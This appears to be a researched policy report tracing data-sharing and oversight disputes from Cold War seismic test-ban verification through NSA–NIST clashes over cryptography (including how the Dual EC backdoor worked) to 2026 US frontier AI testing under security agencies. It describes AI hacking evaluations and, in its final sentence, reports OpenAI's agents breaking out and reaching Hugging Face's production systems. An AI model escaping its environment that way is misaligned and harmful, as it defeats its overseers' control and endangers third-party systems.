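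A second check used arrival times that the Soviets had published for decades, including some from a station at Semipalatinsk. The Soviets withheld the wave heights, but waves that arrive late have usually also lost more energy. Evernden and Marsh estimated a bias of 0.45 from the times alone. As in the mosaic argument, published data revealed a hidden fact, but here that fact helped to clear the Soviets.

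Evernden and Marsh did something similar with American tests, using the explosion depths that Washington announced to estimate the yields, most of which it kept classified. Engineers usually buried a bomb at about 450 feet multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons, so a depth of 2,000 feet suggests about 88 kilotons. The method was too rough for individual tests, but it revealed the general pattern of the American programme.

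The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* doubted that a correction solved the problem. It called any assumed bias an educated guess and argued that comparing Soviet tests at the same site still suggested violations. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest tests there averaged about 175 kilotons, slightly above the treaty limit. They thought details of the rock or small errors in the formula might explain the excess.

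The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about the same number of American tests when analysts treated them the same way. Any method with random error will overestimate about half of the tests conducted at exactly 150 kilotons, making them appear to exceed the limit. The evidence therefore ruled out the enormous violations the Nevada formula implied, though it could not prove that every test was legal.

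The security establishment was also divided. Internal documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, reported no evidence that the Soviets had cheated. By 1987, official estimates were moving towards the larger correction.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) openly stated the political aim of showing that verification need not prevent a test ban. One of the American scientists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that the Soviets probably had motives besides science but the experiments could still be valuable.

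The first station near Semipalatinsk opened on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* by Berger, Brune and colleagues. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project the same day (CPSU CC, 1986). It accepted a memo from six senior officials, including the defence minister, a deputy head of the KGB and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons. The committee put the Academy in charge of receiving the Americans and told the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in Pravda and television coverage.

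The Soviet Union had refused foreign stations for decades, but accepting them became less risky after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The tests did not resume until February 1987, so at first the instruments had no Soviet tests to record. They could still measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and one picked up a ten-ton chemical explosion 255 km away.

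The work probably contributed more politically than scientifically, because it showed that American scientists could work near the Soviet test site. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credit it with showing that the accusations of cheating were mistaken and getting the stalled negotiations moving. This overstates its scientific role, since open studies had already found the bias. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 the 150-kiloton treaty finally came into force.

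### Who can see the treaty's data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted the experts' seismic design and added networks to detect sound waves in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. The data centre in Vienna took over distribution from the trial centre on 20 February 2000, as North and Stead report. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* describes the political and institutional obstacles that kept the treaty from taking full legal effect for more than a decade. A preparatory commission has run the monitoring system in the meantime.

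Governments that have signed the treaty can receive both the raw data and the centre's analyses, usually through a national data centre. The Vienna staff report what the instruments detected but leave governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty also allows governments to use evidence from their own satellites and sensors without requiring them to add those systems to the common network.

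In December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The treaty's stations had recorded the earthquake, but the commission had no arrangement for sending their data to tsunami warning centres. Member governments let it send the data on a trial basis in 2005 and approved a permanent arrangement in 2006.

Researchers have had less success getting the data. They can go through a national centre or apply to the commission for a particular project, under a contract that limits what they may pass on. These restrictions matter less for earthquakes, because civilian networks publish recordings that anyone can use, as Tripathy-Lang and Bohon describe. Dahlman adds that in many places the civilian and treaty stations together can detect far more than the treaty stations alone. The restrictions matter more for radioactive gases, which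 few public networks measure.

### Why sharing won

Military funding made the open network possible. According to the Seismological Society of America, Defense Department agencies, led by the department's research agency, developed the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations from the start of Vela. The department paid because it wanted to detect Soviet tests, and giving instruments to foreign universities was a cheap way to get records from around the world.

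Defence bodies also resisted sharing. The Atomic Energy Commission played down how far away instruments had detected the Rainier nuclear test, and officials later defended a correction that their own department's research had contradicted. In 1960 a Defense Department study estimated that 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and hired icebreakers, and the government declared it invalid within weeks. The military had no single position on sharing, because offices with different jobs had different reasons to want or fear a test ban.

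The lasting compromise was to run national and shared systems side by side, so the Air Force never had to give up its secret network to make the civilian one possible. Some stations served both purposes. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build a large American-financed array in Norway, at a time of what PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls "maximum secrecy and minimal trust". Members of the array's staff later helped the Group of Scientific Experts design the treaty's system. Under this arrangement, a government with a secret system can still make an accusation that others cannot fully check, but they can compare it with the shared data. Congress had no such data when Romney testified in 1959.

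Scientists kept the work going when diplomacy stalled, partly because they wanted the records for their own research. But they could not get Soviet stations into the open network, and Moscow changed its policy only under Gorbachev. The treaty had even less to do with how sharing began, since the open network was more than 30 years old by 1996. The treaty added a permanent centre to receive data and required governments to host stations and send in their data.

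Seismic waves also cross borders. A country could refuse to host a seismometer, but it could not stop Norway from recording its nuclear tests, so it had less to lose by sharing its own records. Outsiders can similarly examine an open-weight AI model without its developer's cooperation, but they have no comparable way to observe an unreleased one.

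## What happened when the NSA contested civilian control of cryptography and computer security?

Since the 1970s, the NSA and the standards agency now called NIST have repeatedly clashed over who should set the rules for protecting civilian data. These clashes are the closest precedent for the dispute over AI testing, which involves the same two agencies.

The NSA both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so it benefits when foreigners use weak encryption and Americans use strong encryption. These aims can conflict. The conflict mattered less while few people outside governments studied cryptography, but then university researchers began to publish their own methods. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography in 1976, the NSA acknowledged that they had worked without access to secret material. According to an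 internal history declassified in 2009, the agency still regarded their technique as classified.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its members might be breaking arms export law by publishing and discussing work on cryptography. Hellman's group was due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but newspapers soon reported that he worked for the NSA. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) describes the letter as treating a paper on cryptography as the legal equivalent of a nuclear weapons export.

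A Stanford lawyer advised the group that it could publish, and the symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them if the government prosecuted, which it never did.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed researchers. But the committee thought the export rules were so vague that the uncertainty itself discouraged research.

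Two secrecy orders in 1978 did have legal force. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent. About six months later, the Patent Office told him that anyone who disclosed the device's principles, except to federal agents, risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the office did not say why it had imposed the order, how long it would last or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

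### Inman's case for restraint

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director from 1977 to 1981, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship, but he wanted limits on publication. The government feared that foreign states would adopt published methods that the NSA could not break, or would learn from published attacks that their own codes were weak. It also worried about American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein reports that some encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing new equipment to last until 2030. Engineers often modified old machines a little at a time, so a paper about a new design could also expose an old one.

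These are protective reasons, and the concern about old equipment was strong because replacing equipment in this field took decades. But Wallerstein also describes how too much secrecy could damage national security. American businesses increasingly depended on electronic records that a foreign agent could falsify, and they needed good encryption to prevent this.

Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which controls information about nuclear weapons. An NSA history quoted in the comments on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014) called the bill "dead on arrival". The agency also tried to influence research through funding. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest,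 two of the inventors of the RSA system. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men seek NSA funding instead.

The NSF funded both researchers anyway. But it wanted Adleman to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. MIT pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

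Meanwhile, an association of universities had set up a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was needed. None had sought a security clearance for the work. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but nobody would have to comply with its decision. The NSA's director would appoint two members of the committee and the President's science adviser the other three.

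Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that a voluntary system might become compulsory and that officials would cite the group's report to support government controls.

By the time Wallerstein wrote, about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA had raised security concerns about only two, and it settled both with the authors. This suggests that little academic work threatened the NSA, although researchers with more sensitive papers may not have submitted them. The agency worried that a major breakthrough might get past the system, or that a journal's reviewers would read a dangerous paper before the agency objected. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that the system had failed and that Congress should legislate.

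Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as anyone. AI is a far larger field, and many of its best experts work for companies.

### A military role in civilian computers

By the mid-1980s the dispute had moved from what researchers could publish to who should protect the government's computers. On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive set a single policy for telephones and computers on the grounds that the technologies were merging.

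The directive made the NSA's director the "national manager" for this work. Some of the work was uncontroversial. According to *Cryptolog*, the NSA's in-house journal, the agency had to provide secure telephone service for as many as 500,000 users from 1987. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, welcomed the directive as a step towards protecting classified information and other information that affected national security.

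The controversy was over information that was neither classified nor clearly related to national security. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group, a committee under Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). It covered information whose loss could harm "other" government interests, including economic, financial and agricultural ones. Classification required officials to identify potential damage to national security, but the new category let them apply security rules to a crop forecast without doing so. Congress objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

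### The law of 1987 and the memorandum of 1989

Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987. It made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, responsible for the security standards of the government's unclassified computer systems. The NSA kept its responsibility for classified systems and could advise on the rest. The act also created an advisory board of people from inside and outside the government.

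In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would work together. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, quotes it in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Under the memorandum, each agency appointed half the members of a working group. Before NIST made new techniques for protecting sensitive federal data public, the group had to check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could refer the matter to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could go as high as the President, but NIST could not act on it in the meantime.

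Critics said this gave the NSA back much of the influence that Congress had taken away. The NSA could block a standard for as long as the disagreement lasted, without having to win the argument. NIST could not use delay in the same way, since its job was to publish standards. Felten thought the clause would have been inappropriate, and possibly inconsistent with the law, if officials had understood it as an effective veto. A new memorandum in 2010 dropped the rule that froze disputed work but still required review before publication.

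The White House also narrowed the NSA's formal role in 1990, when it replaced NSDD-145 with a directive that applied only to national security systems. But in 1994 the staff of a government security board proposed giving defence and intelligence agencies more authority over unclassified information again, contrary to the division of work in the 1987 act. Congress confirmed that division in 2002, when it made NIST responsible for standards for systems outside national security and required it to consult other agencies, including the NSA.

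The NSA's influence was clearest in 1994, when NIST issued a standard for encrypting telephone calls that let the government hold copies of the keys. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it classified, so most outside experts could not examine it. Few people bought telephones that used the standard.

### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

NIST had good reasons to consult the NSA, as the agencies' first joint project shows. In 1973 the Bureau of Standards invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It received few and asked again in 1974. After consulting the NSA, it chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

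The NSA helped indirectly with the design of the S-boxes, the small tables that DES uses to scramble data. IBM would not explain all its design choices because the NSA had asked the company to keep secret some of what it had learned during testing, so outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness. In fact, the tables protected DES from differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and studies how the results differ. Academic researchers discovered this method only around 1990.

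Explaining the change in 1977 would have revealed a powerful attack to other governments, so the NSA had a real secret to protect. But because the agency stayed silent, the improvement looked like sabotage for more than a decade.

The agency also convinced IBM to accept a shorter key. IBM's earlier cipher had used 128 bits, and Felten gives the length first proposed for DES as 64, but the final version had 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the cut from 64 bits to 56 reduced the number by a factor of 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key within a day. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken the same machine up to 256 days.

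Most of the scientists whom the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted thought the shorter key would be good enough for five to ten years. They were probably right, but the government went on using DES for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Felten knew of no technical justification for the shorter key, which did not make the cipher faster, and thought it might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. The Senate investigators found that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the decisions. Both accounts could be right, since the agency may have wanted a cipher that resisted clever attacks but that a government with enough money could still break by trying every key.

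### The random number generator

Encryption needs secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers usually produce them with a random number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can read most of what the computer encrypts. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included four generators, one of which the NSA had supplied. It was called Dual EC and used elliptic curves.

Dual EC starts from a secret number, s<sub>1</sub>, and two fixed public points on a curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point, and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. At each step the generator calculates

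s<sub>n+1</sub> = x(s<sub>n</sub>P)

and outputs x(s<sub>n+1</sub>Q) after removing 16 bits.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits to recover the point s<sub>n+1</sub>Q. Multiplying that point by d gives s<sub>n+1</sub>P, whose first coordinate is s<sub>n+2</sub>, the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is extremely hard.

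NIST learned of this possibility in 2005. In 2006, researchers found that the outputs were also not quite random, because the generator removed too few bits. Removing more would also have made the secret route impractical. If the generator had removed 128 of the 256 bits, for example, the eavesdropper would have had 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities to try. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

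NIST did add a method for choosing new points that proved nobody knew d. But it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to get NIST's certification. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, notes that nobody seems ever to have used the alternative. NIST's staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using the generator and that they had thought a secret route unlikely. They told the reviewers that NIST should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have a secret route, instead of whether it believed the algorithm had one.

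Two Microsoft researchers described the problem publicly in 2007, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST replied to one critic that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers and did not plan to withdraw the generator.

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption products and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, a random number generator it had standardised. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door into it. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, since nobody has published d, the secret number that would open the back door.

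The generator was probably not widely used. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), many experts had long avoided it because they were suspicious of it. Still, more than 50 certified products included it, and some versions of a popular software library used it by default. Felten warned that a company, or a dishonest employee, could substitute new points to create their own backdoor. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had altered the software in its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q.

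### The outside review

NIST's director asked for an outside review in early 2014. The seven reviewers included Rivest, whose grant Inman had questioned in 1980, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. They praised NIST's staff for their candour. At first they could not see all the correspondence between the two agencies, because the NSA had to clear it and NIST could only ask the NSA to hurry. The NSA also sent nobody to the main meeting.

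NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST develop its standards openly and employ more cryptographers. It said NIST could still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge it and reject it when necessary. It also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement prevented NIST from making the best standards. Cerf said more strongly that the NSA must have no veto.

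Kelsey, who worked on the generator standard at NIST, said the institute had often left NSA co-authors off its title pages, partly because getting the NSA's clearance to name them took time. Under its new procedures, Kelsey said, NIST would name every co-author, answer public comments publicly and require outside analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey thought these procedures alone would mostly not be enough to prevent another Dual EC, and that more independent expertise and a different attitude to the NSA would help more.

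### The seeds that looked suspicious

The scandal also renewed suspicion of the elliptic curves that NIST had recommended since 2000, including P-256. A program generates each of these curves from a starting number called a seed, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The program scrambles the seed, so the NSA could not directly pick the curve it wanted. But if it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a weak one by trying about a million seeds.

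In 2014, NIST's staff could not tell reviewers how many seeds the NSA had tried when it generated the elliptic curves in NIST's standards. The reviewers therefore could not rule out that the NSA had tried seeds until one produced a curve it could break, though nobody had evidence that it had. Edward Felten, one of the reviewers, recommended that NIST generate new curves from seeds chosen at random in public.

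In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program that reproduced them. The run that produced P-256, for example, began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Before then, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke about his boss giving him and a colleague a raise. Solinas could not remember the exact words and died in 2023.

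This finding sharply limits what the NSA could have done. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion (2<sup>30</sup>) choices. One theory of how it might have planted a weakness required 2<sup>70</sup> choices, about a trillion times as many. A billion choices would still be enough to find a weakness that affected one curve in a million, but researchers would probably have noticed such a common weakness in more than 25 years of study.

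The same runs produced about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA supplied. This remains unexplained, though Valsorda suspects that a software bug or an unrecorded check removed the others. The finding also does not address weaknesses that nobody planted, such as those in the underlying mathematics that AI companies disclosed less than two months later.

Valsorda writes that most specialists already trusted the curves, so the suspicion did more harm among non-specialists. Forgetfulness may have been as much to blame as secrecy, because Solinas and his colleague had been willing to talk, but neither remembered the details and they found no records. A short note written in 1997 could have prevented decades of speculation.

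### Legal authority without enough experts

The NSA's expertise benefited civilians more than once. Besides its work on the S-boxes, it suggested a change that strengthened NIST's original Secure Hash Algorithm, which is used to detect altered data. But NIST often could not tell good advice from bad. While working on Dual EC, it had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its staff were dividing their time among many projects. The 1987 act had given NIST the final decision without ensuring that it had enough staff to make it. By 1990 the act's advisory board was writing to officials about NIST's computer security budget.

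NIST deferred to the NSA on Dual EC, so the NSA did not need a veto. The shortage of experts only partly explains this, because outside cryptographers had found both faults and told NIST about them for free. NIST could have asked the NSA how it had chosen P and Q, and left out the generator if the answer was unsatisfactory, without any knowledge of elliptic curves. Kelsey also blamed a small group of editors who played down outside criticism.

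NIST's legal authority still mattered. In 1997 it began an open competition to replace DES, and cryptographers from many countries publicly tried to break each other's designs. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which Cerf cited as the model for future work. The competition gave NIST far more expertise than it could have afforded to hire. NIST's legal authority also let it warn people against using Dual EC within days of the newspaper reports, without waiting for the NSA to agree.

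A civilian AI tester could use outside experts in the same way, though not to check a classified benchmark.

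## How did US testing of frontier AI come under security agencies in 2026?

At the start of May 2026, the Commerce Department appeared to be in charge of testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, for the US government. By December, the NSA's director had the power to decide which models needed special handling, and the director of national intelligence was leading President Trump's AI task force. The executive order behind the NSA director's power is public, but much of the rest of this account comes from officials' short remarks, documents from a lawsuit, and people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

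### The Commerce Department's position in May

On 5 May, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies could take part in its tests, so the NSA could probably learn how a model performed without a new order. But Commerce ran the tests and held the agreements with the companies.

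The public has seen only a few of the centre's 40-odd evaluations. In a later letter praising its published work, Senator Ted Budd cited two reports, from September 2025 and 1 May 2026, both about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had therefore not published most of what it knew about American models even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

The centre was also weaker than the announcement suggested. Its director, Chris Fall, was new. Axios reported that officials had pushed out his predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed Burns, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.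 Transformer adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the three new agreements.

Officials were meanwhile arguing about who should review the most powerful models. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources described the executive order of 2 June as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI days earlier.

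The winners may not have got everything they wanted. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, compared with 30 in the final order. According to TNW, that review would also have been mandatory.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3 of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up a test and a procedure. They were the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA). They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

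The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which had run the government's tests, is guaranteed a role in designing the new process but not in deciding which models are covered.

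The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers. The order therefore does not change CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks.

The order is less clear about who controls the results. It directs the officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Under the interpretation in Budd's letter, the director decides what to share, but the phrase more naturally refers to the decision that a model is covered. If so, the Treasury and CISA also have a say in disclosure and could argue for telling a company about a weakness that the NSA would rather keep secret.

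The procedure is a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it next. Under the text, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the date when the company plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Press reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before release, but the public may get the model well after the partners do. If partners get a model a month before launch, the government could have it two months before launch.

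The order also directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain covered models where appropriate.

Finally, section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. This stops officials from using the section to justify a licence but leaves any other powers they have untouched, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes.

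That distinction mattered ten days later. On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing the government. In response, Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau used its power over exports, which it had never used for a comparable purpose. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

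The filing is one side's account, though it relies mostly on news reports and on a complaint in another lawsuit. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, which complicates the idea that Commerce simply lost out to the security agencies. The filing also suggests that a developer might agree to a voluntary review because it has seen the government halt a rival's best models within hours and knows what officials could do if it refused.

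A second June directive, the national security memorandum NSPM-11, concerned the government's own use of AI. It directed intelligence and defence agencies to work closely with industry and adopt the best models quickly, and encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The memorandum therefore gave the agencies that would judge the models a strong reason to want to buy them.

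### The reported order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The newspaper said the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It said CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the report, but told the newspaper that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

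Nobody has published the instruction. Budd's letter of 26 June refers only to "reports" of it, so the letter is not independent confirmation. Still, the instruction was probably given in some form, because the report named a senior official, the White House did not deny it, and later accounts treat it as fact. Its exact scope is less certain. It may have covered all publication, or only reports that might reveal the new threshold.

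Rumours can spread when a powerful model is used in secret, as an episode that month shows. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, claimed that Mythos had broken into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours, citing the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. According to Defense One (2026), The Economist's defence editor later wrote that a US official had corrected this. The official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. The two accounts are compatible, since a friendly tester can also break in quickly, but outsiders could not tell how alarmed to be.

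### Did CAISI go silent?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July despite the reported pause. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a report on their tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it available for download by 27 July.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where a model runs code of its choosing on the target. The most capable models reached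 that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

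Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The gap on ExploitBench is better evidence that the model was behind. The network in the trial had no defenders, and the testers had built in a path for the attack, so a success does not show that the model could break into a well-run company. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and once Moonshot released the weights, nobody could take them back.

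The security agencies revealed little sensitive information by publishing these results. One of the tests was public, and any government would soon be able to download the model and test it. The American results are more sensitive because the companies had switched off some of the safeguards for the testers, and outsiders can't repeat a test under those conditions, so the report's text gives averages and ranges without naming any American model. The GLM-5.2 assessment did name two American models for comparison, but they were already five and seven months old.

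CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment devoted to an American model since June, but it has continued to publish other work. The centre, by then called CAISSI, helped to issue the October guidance on control incidents and released its draft evaluation guide in November. So "blackout" is the wrong word for what it publishes on methods and Chinese models. The word fits American models better, but the centre had published so little about them before June that it is hard to say how much changed then.

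The Associated Press was harsher, reporting on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Taken literally, this is too broad, but it may be accurate for assessments of particular models. None seems to have followed the Kimi K3 report, which CAISI last updated on 12 August.

Britain has been more open about American models. UK AISI published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on hacking challenges and simulated networks, even though that model family had caused much of the alarm in Washington. In mid-July, it also compared open and closed models on 70 shorter tasks, with five attempts at each. This openness weakens the case for keeping similar American scores secret, though a score on the classified benchmark could still help someone estimate its threshold.

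### A framework for companies' eyes only

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished on time and discussions with industry were under way. The official would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. The official replied that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

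Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the AI framework. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration did not plan to release it. Uninvited companies could not learn the rules that might apply to their next model.

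The public knows about the framework's contents only through unnamed people whom officials had briefed. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's filing, the framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define "closed" or "advanced". The model would stay for up to 30 days in a high-security environment that logged every use, and even the company's own employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the government would review the model.

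The framework excludes open models, and Defense One also reported that the White House had told major developers this. The exclusion makes sense for a Chinese model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot was unlikely to send to the NSA a month before release. It makes less sense for an American company that plans to publish a model's weights, because a government review could only make a difference before release. Afterwards, the company can't recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards.

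The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the briefing, but there is no evidence that the meeting affected the decision. The exclusion fits what CAISI continued to publish. Both of its July assessments covered models that anyone could download or would soon be able to, while the NSA's new process covered the closed ones.

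Pressure to release the document grew over the next month. In August, senators wrote to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and two White House directors about access to AI models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). TNW attributes the later pressure to two events. OpenAI's agents broke out and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then released a powerful new model, Astra.

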